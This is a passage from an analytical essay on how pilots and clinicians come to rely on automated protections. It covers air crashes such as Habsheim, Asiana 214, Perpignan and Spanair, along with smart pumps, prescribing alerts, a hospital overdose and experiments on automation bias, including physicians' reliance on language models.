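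This incident is weak evidence that pilots rely on the protection to stop them. The captain pulled back to hold his altitude, unaware that anything was limiting him, and BEA did not suggest that either pilot monitored the speed less closely because of the protection. It is more worrying that the protection corrected a serious mistake without the captain's knowledge, so pulling back at very low speed seemed to him to have worked. In alternate law, holding the stick back for the same ten seconds could have stalled the aircraft less than 4,000 feet above the ground.

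Air France had already received five reports from crews about flying with only the autopilot engaged, and had warned its pilots about it five months earlier. Its remedy was to increase automation, and use of automatic thrust on landing rose from 5% in November 2011 to 56% a year later.

### Habsheim, 1988

On 26 June 1988, a newly delivered A320 chartered from Air France carried 130 passengers over an air show at the small airfield of Habsheim, in eastern France. The crew were to make one slow pass at 100 feet with the wheels down and then a fast one, according to *Case Study Air France 296* on Code7700, a website for professional pilots. On the slow pass, the aircraft flew into trees beyond the runway. Three passengers died, as the French transport minister confirmed in a parliamentary answer, *Question écrite n° 1219* (Assemblée nationale). In another answer to the Assemblée nationale,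 the government noted that a 1984 order already banned passengers from such flights.

The captain, Michel Asseline, planned to fly the slow pass at the highest angle of attack that the aircraft allowed. The high angle of attack protection was active, and the aircraft did not stall. Alpha floor, a separate function that automatically applies full thrust when the angle of attack gets too high, was inhibited. It would have accelerated the aircraft and spoiled the display. An anonymous contributor to *AF 447 Thread No. 8*, on a pilots' forum, explains that the captain held down the automatic thrust's disconnect buttons to disable it, which also disabled alpha floor. In any case, alpha floor does not operate below 100 feet on approach, because it would interfere with landing.

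The aircraft came down to about 30 feet, lower than the trees ahead. The official commission of inquiry attributed the accident to the very low height, slow and falling speed, idling engines and late application of power. According to Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, the commission also said that if the crew did not mean to go below 100 feet, they may not have taken proper account of what they could see and hear about their height.

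Jet engines take several seconds to build up thrust from idle. Envelope protection could prevent a stall during that time, but the captain could not climb over the trees until thrust increased, because an aircraft flying slowly at its maximum angle of attack has no spare lift.

Asseline has always disputed the commission's findings, maintaining that the engines responded late and that the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, moved nose-down while he was pulling back. The commission found that the engines had behaved normally, and a French court later convicted him of involuntary manslaughter. The elevators may have moved as he described because the stall protection was holding its limit. A post in another forum thread, *Pilot handling skills under threat, says Airbus*, describes a test flight in which investigators repeated his inputs, saw the same nose-down movement,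 and traced it to that protection. The post is anonymous and deserves little weight, but its explanation fits the way the protection works.

Risk compensation fits Habsheim best of the ideas defined earlier. Few captains would plan to fly a loaded airliner at the edge of a stall, 100 feet up, if nothing would stop it from stalling. Still, the inference rests on one flight, and display pilots took risks long before fly-by-wire. The crew had also switched off alpha floor themselves and meant to manage the thrust by hand, so this was not a silent lapse. Asseline was right to be confident that the aircraft would not stall, but the stall protection did not cover the danger from his low height and idling engines.

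### San Francisco, 2013

The Boeing 777 has an autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust to hold the speed the crew has selected. If the aircraft becomes too slow while the autothrottle is off, the autothrottle turns itself on, a feature known as "wake-up". Roger Cox, who investigated the crash of Asiana flight 214 for the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains the feature in *Automation exceptions and flight path management*. With landing flaps set, wake-up activates once the speed has been 8 knots below the reference landing speed for one second. The reference speed on the Asiana flight was 132 knots, so the crew might have expected the autothrottle to add thrust at about 124 knots.

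The exception is HOLD mode, in which the autothrottle leaves the thrust levers where the pilot puts them and does not activate automatically if the aircraft gets too slow. Informa Markets points out that a fully disconnected autothrottle would have rescued a slow aircraft, but one still connected in HOLD would not.

The pilot flying was an experienced A320 captain training on the 777. He had flown it on a visual approach without electronic vertical guidance only in a simulator. The instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time, and a relief first officer sat behind them. Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above the correct path. To descend faster, the trainee captain selected an autopilot mode called flight level change, but he had already set 3,000 feet as the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the approach, so the aircraft began to climb.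 He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, and none of the three pilots noticed that this put the autothrottle into HOLD.

The crew then switched off the flight directors, but never had both off at the same moment. According to *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (NTSB, 2014), this would have returned the autothrottle to holding the approach speed of 137 knots. The rest of the descent took little more than a minute. Cox and Lacagnina (2014), in *Mismanaged Descent*, give these figures:

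| Height | Speed | State of the approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 ft | 169 knots | Thrust levers at idle |
| 500 ft | 137 knots | On target speed and almost on the correct path, but descending at 1,200 ft a minute with the engines still at idle |
| 219 ft | About 130 knots | Four red lights beside the runway show that the aircraft is far too low |
| 86 ft | 109 knots | Instructor has begun to add thrust |
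| 39 ft | 103 knots | Control column shakes to warn of a stall |

The aircraft hit the seawall about three seconds after the column began to shake. Three of the 291 passengers died. The airline's rules had required the crew to abandon the approach at 500 feet because of the descent rate and idle thrust. They continued, as crews do in about 97% of unstable approaches, according to industry figures cited by the NTSB.

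The NTSB concluded that the crew did not monitor their speed closely enough because of expectancy, workload, fatigue and "automation reliance". Its statement of probable cause lists the mismanaged descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, the poor monitoring of speed and the late decision to go around, but does not mention reliance.

The evidence for reliance is nevertheless much better than in the other two cases, because the pilots described what they had expected. Shortly after the crash, all three told investigators that the autothrottle should have engaged and held the speed. The trainee captain had seen wake-up demonstrated in a simulator and had been "astonished" by it, according to Informa Markets. The pilots had a motive to blame the aircraft, but Cox found that many other 777 pilots were also unaware of the exception. Boeing's manual was unclear about it, and the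 simulator demonstration left it out. One of the airline's instructors had encountered it several times in flight and warned his students, including this captain, but the warning was never added to the company's manuals.

The word HOLD appeared in green in front of each pilot to show the autothrottle's mode. Only someone who already knew about the exception could have recognized it as a warning that the speed protection was gone, so for this crew, wake-up in effect lapsed without warning.

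*Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports the view of William Bramble, the NTSB's human performance investigator, that people monitor automated functions less as their manual work increases, and that training does little to prevent this. His explanation matches the gauge experiments. The instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed, and the trainee took at least 24. Both believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed, and the trainee also thought it guaranteed a minimum speed.

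That accounts for only part of the delay. Cox counts 28 seconds between the speed falling below 137 knots and someone advancing the thrust levers, so roughly 11 seconds passed after the instructor had noticed. Each pilot believed the other was responsible for starting a go-around. The trainee had also not adjusted the trim to relieve the force on the control column, so he was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds when the speed was correct. The few extra pounds needed as the aircraft slowed were easy to miss. His years on the A320, which trims itself, may have contributed.

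Reliance explains only part of what happened. According to Code7700's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*, the crew started the approach too high, then made mistakes with the automation that put them higher still. They also had clear weather, a runway in full view and lights showing that they were too low, and the trainee was flying the descent by hand. Asiana put some of the blame on the aircraft, citing a low-speed alert that came too late for recovery and inconsistent autothrottle logic that disabled the minimum-speed protection (AIN, 2014). The NTSB partly agreed, listing the system's complexity and its inadequate description as contributing factors.

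These explanations are compatible. A more skilful crew would have flown a better approach and not needed the autothrottle's protection. But pilots who knew they had no such protection would have had a strong reason to check their airspeed.

Asiana's policy had been to use as much automation as possible, and Cox writes of the crew that "They trusted the automation and relied on it, as they were taught." In its *Safety Recommendation* (NTSB, 2014), the board told the airline to allow more manual flying in training and on ordinary flights. Air France had moved the other way, towards more automatic thrust. Both changes were reasonable, because Asiana's pilots had too little practice without automation, while Air France's had been combining manual and automatic control in a way that the manufacturer advised against.

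### What pilots say about automation

There is little direct evidence of what line pilots think envelope protection will prevent. Surveys have mostly covered autopilots and flight management computers, which follow a programmed route, and the results may not apply to envelope protection, which pilots almost never trigger.

Hemant Bhana surveyed 273 pilots at a US airline and published the results in AeroSafety World (2010). About 89% said they checked the programmed route against the flight plan on nearly every flight. After an interruption, such as a problem in the cabin, only 20% said they checked the automation's mode that consistently, and 13% said they rarely did. The airline's manual explicitly required the route check but gave little guidance on the mode check. Bhana concluded that clear written procedures reduce complacency, which is plausible, but the survey relied on pilots' own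 reports of what they did.

In the same survey, 69% of pilots were "very confident" that they could switch off all the automation and fly by hand in any weather if it went wrong. The figure may be high for the industry because this airline encouraged hand flying, and it measures confidence rather than skill.

*Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation* reports interviews with pilots at another US airline who had begun training on the Airbus but had not yet flown it. Some described an aircraft that "does everything" and expected their skills to erode. Others disliked having a computer interpret their inputs. Pilots who had flown automated aircraft before had much the same concerns as those who had not, and the researchers concluded that such beliefs circulate in pilot culture. A pilot may therefore expect a great deal of an Airbus before ever flying one. However, the remarks are about automation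 in general and do not show whether these pilots thought the aircraft could stall.

Pilots also learn much about automation after formal training. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60% of participating pilots did not feel fully comfortable with the autopilot and related systems until they had flown the line for about three months. The pilots estimated that 42% of their learning came from line flying. Line flying is a poor way to learn about exceptions, because a pilot can fly for years without encountering one.

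The FAA approached the problem through flight-path management, which is how pilots plan and control where the aircraft goes, with or without automation. By 2010, Rosenkrans's *Flight Path Management (Expanded Version)* was reporting concern about average pilots' ability to monitor the flight path and avoid stalls. A joint working group of regulators and industry published its final report in September 2013. According to Cox, it found that automated systems had contributed significantly to safety, but that pilots sometimes relied on them too much and might be reluctant to intervene. The group recommended that airlines centre their policies on controlling the flight path and stress that pilots are always responsible for it.

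Kathy Abbott, who presented the findings, said that pilots "sometimes abdicated too much responsibility to the automated system", according to the Flight Safety Foundation. She partly blamed airlines, whose preference for automation suggested to pilots that their employers did not trust them to fly. This finding is the best official support for the view that over-reliance is a general problem. But it gives no rate and covers all automation, so it doesn't show how many pilots overestimate stall protection in particular.

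### Accident rates by generation

If reliance on envelope protection made pilots much more dangerous overall, protected aircraft should lose control more often than their predecessors, or at least no less often. They lose control far less often. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides airliners into four generations. Aircraft of the third, introduced from 1980, have electronic displays and flight management computers. Those of the fourth, introduced from 1988, add fly-by-wire and envelope protection. These are the average rates for the ten years to 2025:

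| Accidents per million flights | Third generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal, loss of control in flight | 0.06 | 0 |
| Fatal, flying into terrain under control | 0.01 | 0 |
| Fatal, all causes | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Aircraft destroyed or beyond economic repair | 0.44 | 0.10 |

Luck is unlikely to explain why fourth-generation aircraft have gone a decade without a fatal loss-of-control accident. They made about 21 million flights in 2025, and at the third generation's accident rate, that many flights would produce slightly more than one such accident a year. Airbus puts the fourth generation's lifetime rate of these accidents 91% below the third's.

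The lifetime comparison overstates the newer aircraft's advantage, because the third generation's record includes most of the 1980s, when training, regulation and air traffic control were worse for everyone. The ten-year figures avoid this problem by comparing the same calendar years, but the two fleets still differ in age, routes and operators. The third generation includes old MD-80s and small regional jets as well as recent Boeing 737s.

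Runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, give a rough idea of how much these other differences matter. Envelope protection does little to prevent them, yet the rate of fatal excursions is 60% lower in the fourth generation. If the other differences also cut loss of control by 60%, its rate would be 40% of the older generation's. Over the generations' lifetimes it is actually 9%, and envelope protection is the obvious candidate to explain the further fall of nearly four-fifths. The calculation is rough because Airbus credits better energy management systems with some of the reduction in runway excursions, and better training or newer equipment may not reduce both kinds of accident equally.

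Airbus counts only revenue flights, so its figures leave out the A320 that stalled near Perpignan in 2008 during an acceptance flight, after its angle-of-attack sensors had frozen. Its loss-of-control category also excludes accidents caused primarily by a system failure, so the figures Airbus uses to show a protection's benefit could omit some crashes that began with that protection's failure. Airbus has also left the Boeing 787 crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, out of the entire analysis until investigators establish its cause.

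The three cases above would not be counted as loss-of-control accidents either. The A321 landed safely, the A320 at Habsheim flew into trees without stalling, and the Asiana 777 came down short of the runway. The total fatal accident rate is also much lower for fourth-generation aircraft, which is evidence against the idea that reliance has moved the danger into other categories.

The figures also do not separate hard limits from soft ones. The fourth generation includes the Boeing 777 and 787, whose pilots can override the protections by using more force. Airbus aircraft made 79% of the generation's flights in 2025, so the averages mostly describe aircraft with hard limits, but they do not show that hard limits are safer.

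These accident rates already include the effect of any carelessness that the protections encourage. Pilots of protected aircraft may watch their speed less closely than earlier pilots did, but not so much less that it cancels the benefit, as the break-even formula would predict for a protection that nearly always works. The rates are much less informative about the rare flights on which the protection is not working. Almost every flight in the statistics stayed in normal law throughout, so the averages would barely change even if pilots were considerably worse than earlier generations at handling an unprotected aircraft.

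## Clinicians who count on the computer to object

Nurses and doctors run into dose limits and drug alerts in ordinary work, whereas an airline pilot can go years without triggering a stall protection. Clinicians therefore have many more chances to learn what the software catches and to form habits around it.

### Hard limits at the bedside

In 2010, Trbovich, Pinkney, Cafazzo and colleagues published a test of how well nurses caught errors in a simulated hospital unit. The nurses used three kinds of infusion pump: a traditional pump with no dose limits, a smart pump, and a smart pump with a barcode reader. When a wrong dose was beyond the smart pumps' hard limit, 38% of nurses corrected it on the traditional pump, 75% on the smart pump, and 79% on the barcode pump. When a wrong dose was beyond only the soft limit, the type of pump made no significant difference. PSNet, AHRQ's patient-safety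 website, took the results to mean that smart pumps may reduce errors if hospitals combine them with barcodes or use only hard limits.

Nurses using the traditional pump had to catch the wrong dose themselves, and 62% of them failed to. The hard limit reduced that share to about a quarter. Nurses can still bypass a hard limit by programming the pump outside its drug library.

The experiment shows what hard limits achieve, but it provides little evidence about reliance, because the pump blocks the error whether the nurse has given up checking or checked and made a slip. To detect reliance, researchers would have to compare how often nurses notice an error that the pump cannot catch, with and without limits on the pump. The result for soft limits is hard to interpret for the same reason. The warnings may have helped some nurses and made others less careful, so that the effects cancelled out,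 or nurses may have confirmed the dose despite the warning.

Records from a neonatal intensive care unit suggest that nurses often just confirm the dose. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* covers more than 370,000 infusion starts between 2014 and 2016. Staff overrode 79% of the warnings at soft maximum limits. Hard limits stopped 160 attempts, some at 7 to 29 times the maximum dose. If the staff were no better at catching errors unaided than the nurses in the simulation, roughly 100 of those doses would have reached a baby without the hard limits.

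Although staff in this unit overrode most soft warnings, they reprogrammed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after one, 13 times as many as the hard limits stopped. Most of those 2,093 doses were probably much less dangerous than the ones the hard limits stopped, but a warning that people usually dismiss can still prevent some harm.

### The San Francisco overdose

In 2013, a children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ tablets of Septra, a common antibiotic, instead of one. He had come in for a colonoscopy and took the same drug at home. Later he complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He then had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived after about an extra week in intensive care.

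Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, interviewed the staff involved for his book *The Digital Doctor*. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he recalled that doctors had long waited for computers to prevent this kind of error, but that here the computer had acted "partly as the perpetrator".

The error began when a pharmacist asked the doctor to change her original order to 160 mg, or one tablet, as Salber explains in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*. The software kept the unit the doctor had last used, which was milligrams per kilogram of body weight. She typed 160, meaning milligrams, and the computer ordered 160 mg, or one tablet, for every kilogram the boy weighed. The doctor had entered the number the pharmacist wanted, so she had some reason to think they had already settled the dose.

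In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter says that the software alerted both the doctor and the pharmacist, and that both ignored the alerts. The pharmacist shared a cramped room with three colleagues and was getting alerts on almost every other drug. Mark Graban, who was interviewing Wachter and had read the book, added that the pharmacist knew the doctor was good and assumed the order was part of a new protocol.

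The order then went to a pharmacy robot, which packed all the tablets. In earlier years a technician would have poured them from a jar, and Wachter thinks the technician would have stopped about halfway and asked what was going on.

The nurse was the last person who could have stopped the overdose. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), she was working on an unfamiliar ward and thought the dose was strange. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. She reasoned that a doctor and a pharmacist must have approved the order, and that she could find out for certain whether it was right by using the barcode scanner. She scanned one tablet, and the system showed that she needed 38 more. The boy took them without protest because his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before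 the procedure.

The scanner was working correctly. It is designed to check that the nurse gives what the doctor ordered and the pharmacist approved, or, as Wachter puts it, to "defend the order", so it could not catch a wrong order. The nurse took a match with the order as evidence that the order was safe.

She also counted the same approval several times. Only the two alerts compared the dose with what was reasonable for the patient. The robot and the scanner took the dose from the order, so they would have passed any number of tablets. Suppose the doctor and the pharmacist would each have independently caught nine in ten wrong doses. One in 100 wrong doses would then reach the nurse. If she believed the scanner was an equally good third check, she would have lowered her estimate to about one in 1,000 after a successful scan, although the scan had not tested whether the dose was reasonable.

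Accounts of the case disagree on an important detail, whether the system warned the nurse. The Hospitalist reports that safety checks flagged the dose at every stage and that staff went ahead because they trusted the record. In Wachter's version, which is based on interviews with the participants, the system warned the doctor and the pharmacist, who disregarded it, but gave only confirmation to the nurse, who deferred to it.

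The nurse's mistake is closer to automation bias than to complacency as defined earlier. She noticed the problem and looked for a way to check it, but she accepted the scan instead of asking someone. Wachter also mentions that the nurse feared looking stupid and felt she had no real permission to stop the process, so reliance was not the only cause. But she described what she had expected the scanner to do, as the Asiana pilots did with the autothrottle, and her description is better evidence of reliance than the outcome alone.

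AHRQ describes a similar case at another hospital, where the admitting doctor and the pharmacist each assumed that a patient had received antibiotics because the order was in the computer. Neither checked, and the patient had not received them. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a case in which a member of a hospital's pharmacy staff accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, in place of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug. A nurse saw that the drug name on the cabinet's display differed from a handwritten entry in the patient's medication record, but trusted the display.

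### Experiments on silence

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested what people do when prescribing software fails to warn them of a danger. They recruited 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student worked through nine invented cases, reading a short history and prescribing from a list of medicines. One medicine in each case was clearly dangerous for that patient. Students could find the danger in a drug reference available on the same screens.

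In three of the cases, the software did no checking, and the students knew this. In another three, it correctly flagged the dangerous drug. In the remaining three, it missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the reference.

| What the software did | Cases in which students missed the dangerous drug | Cases in which students wrongly withheld a safe drug |
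|---|---|---|
| No checking | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alert | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| No alert about the dangerous drug, false alarm about a safe one | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts were very valuable, since students without the software missed almost half the dangerous drugs. But when the software was on and didn't flag the dangerous drug, students missed it far more often than they did without the software. The dangerous drugs were just as easy to look up in both cases, so the students had evidently left some of the searching to the software.

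The design does not completely separate the effect of a missing alert from the effect of a false one. Whenever the software missed the dangerous drug, it also raised a false alarm, which may have persuaded students that they had found the only problem in the case. The false alarm would also have shown them that the software was running. A system that has stopped working raises no alarms at all, so these results are better evidence about gaps in coverage than about lapses.

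The students' results also complicate the theory that reliance comes from divided attention. In the 1993 gauge experiments, people monitored the automation well if they had nothing else to do. The students had only prescribing to do but still relied on the software, and neither interruptions nor longer cases significantly increased that reliance. However, longer cases barely changed their error rate without the software, so the task may not have been hard enough to test the theory. Lyell and colleagues suggest that how hard the automation is to check may also matter. Looking up every drug takes more work than glancing at a gauge, so people may skip it even when nothing distracts them.

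The participants were students, few had any training in electronic prescribing, and no patient could be harmed. Experienced doctors know more drugs by heart and may need the alerts less. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what happens on a ward, although new doctors, who do much of the routine prescribing in hospitals, are fairly similar to these students.

Radiologists, who are trained specialists, use computer-aided detection software to mark places on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, that may show cancer. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) found that people reading the images became less able to detect cancers that the software had not marked. The same group's 2005 paper, *Automation bias in medical decision making*, concentrated on cancers that the software missed,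 including cases in which it marked somewhere else. Like the false alarm in the prescribing experiment, a mark in the wrong place may give the reader something to examine and a reason to stop there.

Later experiments showed the same pattern. According to *The message matters*, people miss fewer cancers when the software marks them correctly, but when it fails to mark a cancer, they miss more than they would with no software. As in the flight simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues, the second comparison covers only the computer's failures, so the software could still save lives overall.

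### Faulty advice from AI

Clinicians were following wrong advice from computers long before large language models existed. PSQH cites a 2012 review in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for a computer's mistaken advice between 6% and 11% of the time. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, recounts a study of software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and patients were given unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. In another experiment, radiologists misread mammograms when a supposed AI program suggested the wrong classification.

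The problem persists with language models. A 2026 review, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, reports a randomised controlled trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art language model to help with diagnosis showed significant automation bias even when the model was wrong. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a hospital's incident reports, because physicians who choose to consult a model may differ from those who don't.

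The trial studied commission errors, so it is only indirect evidence about omission errors. But the two may be harder to separate with a language model than with an alert system. Suppose a doctor asks a model for a treatment plan and gets a fluent, detailed answer that does not mention a dangerous drug interaction. The doctor has received advice, but may also take the missing warning as a sign that the model checked for interactions and found none.

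Models are improving quickly, so a trial cannot show how often the latest ones give bad advice. Its finding about physicians is likely to hold for longer. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but Bailey and Scerbo's experiments suggest that people will watch a more reliable system less closely and be worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

### What the software checks

*Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* describes a survey by Husch and colleagues of every infusion running in one hospital, all on ordinary pumps. They found 37 infusions with the wrong rate and 14 with the wrong drug, and estimated that smart pumps working on their own would have prevented only one of these errors. A wrong rate can still fall within a drug's limits. The survey covered a single hospital and counted errors regardless of how much harm they could do.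 Smart pumps are much better at stopping the rare enormous overdose, as the neonatal records show.

Order-entry software covers more kinds of danger, but the simulated-order tests showed that it catches allergy conflicts far more reliably than orders unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis. Suppose that one order in 100 conflicts with an allergy and another is unsuitable for the diagnosis. If the software performs at the 2018 scores of 98.4% for allergies and 33.2% for diagnoses, with no false alarms, then when no alert appears, the risk of an allergy conflict falls to about one in 6,200, but the risk of an order unsuitable for the diagnosis falls only to about one in 150.

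The prescribing experiment gives a rough idea of how much coverage such software needs. Students missed 49% of dangerous drugs without the software. With it, they missed 8.3% when an alert appeared and 77.8% when none did. If those rates held in general, the software would have to flag more than about 41% of dangerous drugs to reduce misses overall. The threshold in the flight simulator experiment was about 93%, mainly because participants there missed only 3% of events unaided, which left less room for an imperfect aid to help.

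| Type of danger | Software's score in 2018 | Dangerous orders missed at the students' rates, with software | Without software |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types together | 65.6% | 32% | 49% |
| Drug unsuitable for the diagnosis | 33.2% | 55% | 49% |

On these assumptions, the average hospital's software prevents many errors overall but makes doctors slightly worse at catching drugs that are wrong for the diagnosis. The calculation combines laboratory results from students with hospitals' test scores, so the exact figures mean little. But it shows how software can help overall and still do harm in a category of error that it covers poorly.

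More recent test results are less informative on this point. About 88% of hospitals now meet Leapfrog's 60% standard, but a hospital can meet it even if its software misses two in five common, serious prescribing errors. A doctor who knows only that the hospital passed can't tell which errors the software misses.

### Ignoring alerts while trusting silence

Clinicians override so many alerts that they may not seem to rely on the software. Wachter told WHYY in *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine* that physicians, apparently those at his own hospital, get 30,000 to 40,000 drug-interaction alerts a month. In Health Data Management's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Health IT*, he put the total for all alerts in the hundreds of thousands, or in the millions with intensive care monitors included. No one could think carefully about each of that many alerts.

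Better design helps, but doctors still disregard many alerts. A team at Stanford built an alert suggesting that doctors switch suitable patients from intravenous antibiotics to pills, and designed it to avoid adding to alert fatigue. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), it appeared 6,585 times in 22 months, and doctors accepted it 23.2% of the time. This alert mainly concerned cost and convenience, so refusing it was seldom dangerous. Penn Medicine describes a much more forceful alert, which blocked orders for two drugs that should not be combined. To override it, doctors had to certify, by a deliberately awkward method, that the patient needed both. Even so, they gave the desired response to only 57.2% of alerts.

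Doctors are sometimes right to override an alert, because they may know something that isn't in the software. But if they distrust its alerts this much, why would they trust the absence of one?

One answer is that a doctor can reasonably doubt a system's alerts and still be reassured when none appears, because the two can differ in reliability. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 orders are dangerous, and the software flags 8 of them along with 92 harmless ones. Only 8% of its alerts are right, so a doctor soon learns to expect false alarms. But of the 900 orders that pass without an alert, only two are dangerous, or one in 450, compared with one in 100 before the check.

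In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, radiologists estimated the chance of cancer after learning the computer's result and its false-alarm rate. They took the false-alarm rate into account when the computer had found cancer, but not when it had found none. This is roughly sensible, since a high false-alarm rate greatly weakens a positive result and has little effect on a negative one. It also means that radiologists can lose trust in a system's alarms and still be reassured when it finds nothing.

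Avoiding effort has the same effect. Dismissing an alert takes a click, while reading up on the drug takes several minutes. When there is no alert, carrying on takes no effort. A busy doctor who wants to save time will override alerts and leave unflagged orders unchecked, even without a consistent opinion of how good the software is. In *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, prescribers complained that excessive alerts disrupted their work, and also noted that prescribers could rely on the system too much.

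The two habits are most dangerous when different people have them. When a doctor dismisses an alert, the nurse who receives the order may see no sign that there was one. In the example above, suppose that the doctor overrides nine alerts in ten, regardless of whether they are right. About one in 108 of the orders that go ahead is then dangerous, but a nurse who assumes that the doctor acted on every correct alert would put the risk at about one in 500. The nurse in San Francisco made a similar inference when she reasoned that the order must have passed a doctor and a pharmacist, who had each let it through by ignoring a warning.

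Overrides also reduce how much the software helps. In the prescribing experiment, the students saw few alerts and usually obeyed the correct ones. Doctors who have grown tired of alerts might dismiss more of them. If those doctors were also as likely as the students to assume that an order is safe when no alert appears, software that flags 65.6% of dangerous orders would be no better than no software once they dismissed more than about a third of the correct alerts.

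Hospitals probably do better than that in practice. Medication errors at the Boston hospital mentioned earlier fell by more than half with order entry, though some of the improvement may have come from replacing handwriting. Wachter still favours the technology, and told PSNet that he would not go to a hospital without electronic records, computerised ordering or barcodes.

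## Protections that fail without telling anyone

The software in the prescribing experiment was running when it missed a dangerous drug. Outside the laboratory, a protection can be off for months or years while people keep relying on it.

Silent lapses have several causes. A protection may lose power or have a broken part. In 1987, a Northwest Airlines jet crashed at Detroit after taking off with its flaps retracted, and the warning that should have sounded had no power. A protection's sensors may all give the same wrong value, as they did on an A320 near Perpignan in 2008. Someone may change a code or edit a rule that the protection depends on. A Boston hospital lost an alert about lead testing this way for more than two years. A protection may also work correctly but use outdated data, such as last year's dose limits in an infusion pump.

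### Perpignan, 2008

In November 2008, XL Airways Germany was about to return a leased A320 to Air New Zealand, and the lease required a flight to check the aircraft's systems. Two XL Airways pilots flew it, with an Air New Zealand captain seated behind them. Three days earlier, maintenance workers at Perpignan, in southern France, had rinsed dust off the aircraft. According to Flight Safety Foundation's summary of BEA's final report, workers are supposed to tape over the gaps around the angle-of-attack sensors before rinsing. The workers at Perpignan probably did not do this properly, and water got into at least two of the three sensors.

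Each sensor has a small vane that lines up with the airflow. Electric current heats the vane but not the inside of the sensor, so the water inside froze at 32,000 feet. Two vanes stuck, at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees. These were normal angles for cruising flight, so the readings still looked right.

Comparing sensors exposes a fault only if the faulty sensor disagrees with the others. Two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on the A320 at Perpignan had frozen, and the A330's method of comparing airspeeds, if applied to them, would have kept the two frozen readings and rejected the correct one. On Air France 447, according to Flight Safety Foundation, the computers rejected the faulty data and reverted to a control law with fewer protections, so the lapse was announced. The A320 stayed in normal law, but its stall protection was useless because the frozen sensors kept reporting the angle of attack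 from cruise.

One item on the crew's list was to slow down until that protection acted. Airbus's procedure called for them to be at 10,000 feet or higher, go over the minimum speeds beforehand, and agree how to stop if the protection did not work. But an air traffic controller had refused to let them manoeuvre in ordinary airspace, and they were improvising. The captain first put off the low-speed check, then began it at about 4,000 feet during the approach. When he asked for the speeds, the Air New Zealand captain told him only to slow down until alpha floor, the automatic full thrust, activated, so he had no set speed at which to abandon the check.

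The speed fell quickly from 167 knots. The captain pulled the stick fully back and waited for a protection that could not work. At 99 knots, the third sensor set off the stall warning. He applied full thrust and tried to lower the nose. But while the aircraft was slowing, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface that balances the aircraft, fully nose-up. Together, the stabiliser and the thrust raised the nose more strongly than the sidestick could lower it. Diverging airspeed readings then put the aircraft into direct law, which has no automatic trim. The displays showed a message to trim by hand, but the captain did not do so. The recordings end 62 seconds after the first stall warning, and all seven people on board died.

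The captain flew so slowly only to test the protection, not because he trusted it to rescue him from a mistake. But the crew flew the test as if it were a demonstration and had no plan for a failure, even though the possibility of failure was the reason to test. According to AIN's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010), BEA mainly blamed the improvised procedures, which kept the crew too busy to notice the jammed sensors. More altitude and an agreed minimum speed would have protected them even if they had never noticed. BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* confirms that they made the check in normal law, so they had no message warning them that this flight was different from any other.

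### Madrid, 2008

Flaps extend from the rear edge of a wing and slats from the front edge to give it more lift at low speed. On the MD-82 airliner, a take-off warning sounds a horn and a synthetic voice if the pilots push the throttles forward on the ground without setting the flaps and slats.

On 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 with 172 people on board reached the runway at Madrid and turned back. The probe that measures outside air temperature was reading 104°C because the heater that keeps ice off it in flight was running on the ground. Technicians pulled a circuit breaker to turn off the heater, which the airline's rules allowed when nobody expected icing. By then the flight was late and the cabin was hot.

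*Lift Deficit* (Lacagnina, 2012) describes how the pilots missed the flap check. The last item on the after-start checklist was to check the flaps and slats. When they reached it, the captain asked the first officer to request permission to taxi, and they never went back to the check. During the final checks, the first officer called out a flap setting of 11 degrees, although the flaps were retracted. The investigators thought he had seen what he was used to seeing.

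The take-off warning did not sound. The aircraft lifted off, and within seconds a vibrating control column, a horn and a voice warned of a stall. The first officer asked whether an engine had failed, and someone briefly pulled back the throttles. The aircraft rose no higher than 40 feet before it hit the ground and burned, killing 154 people.

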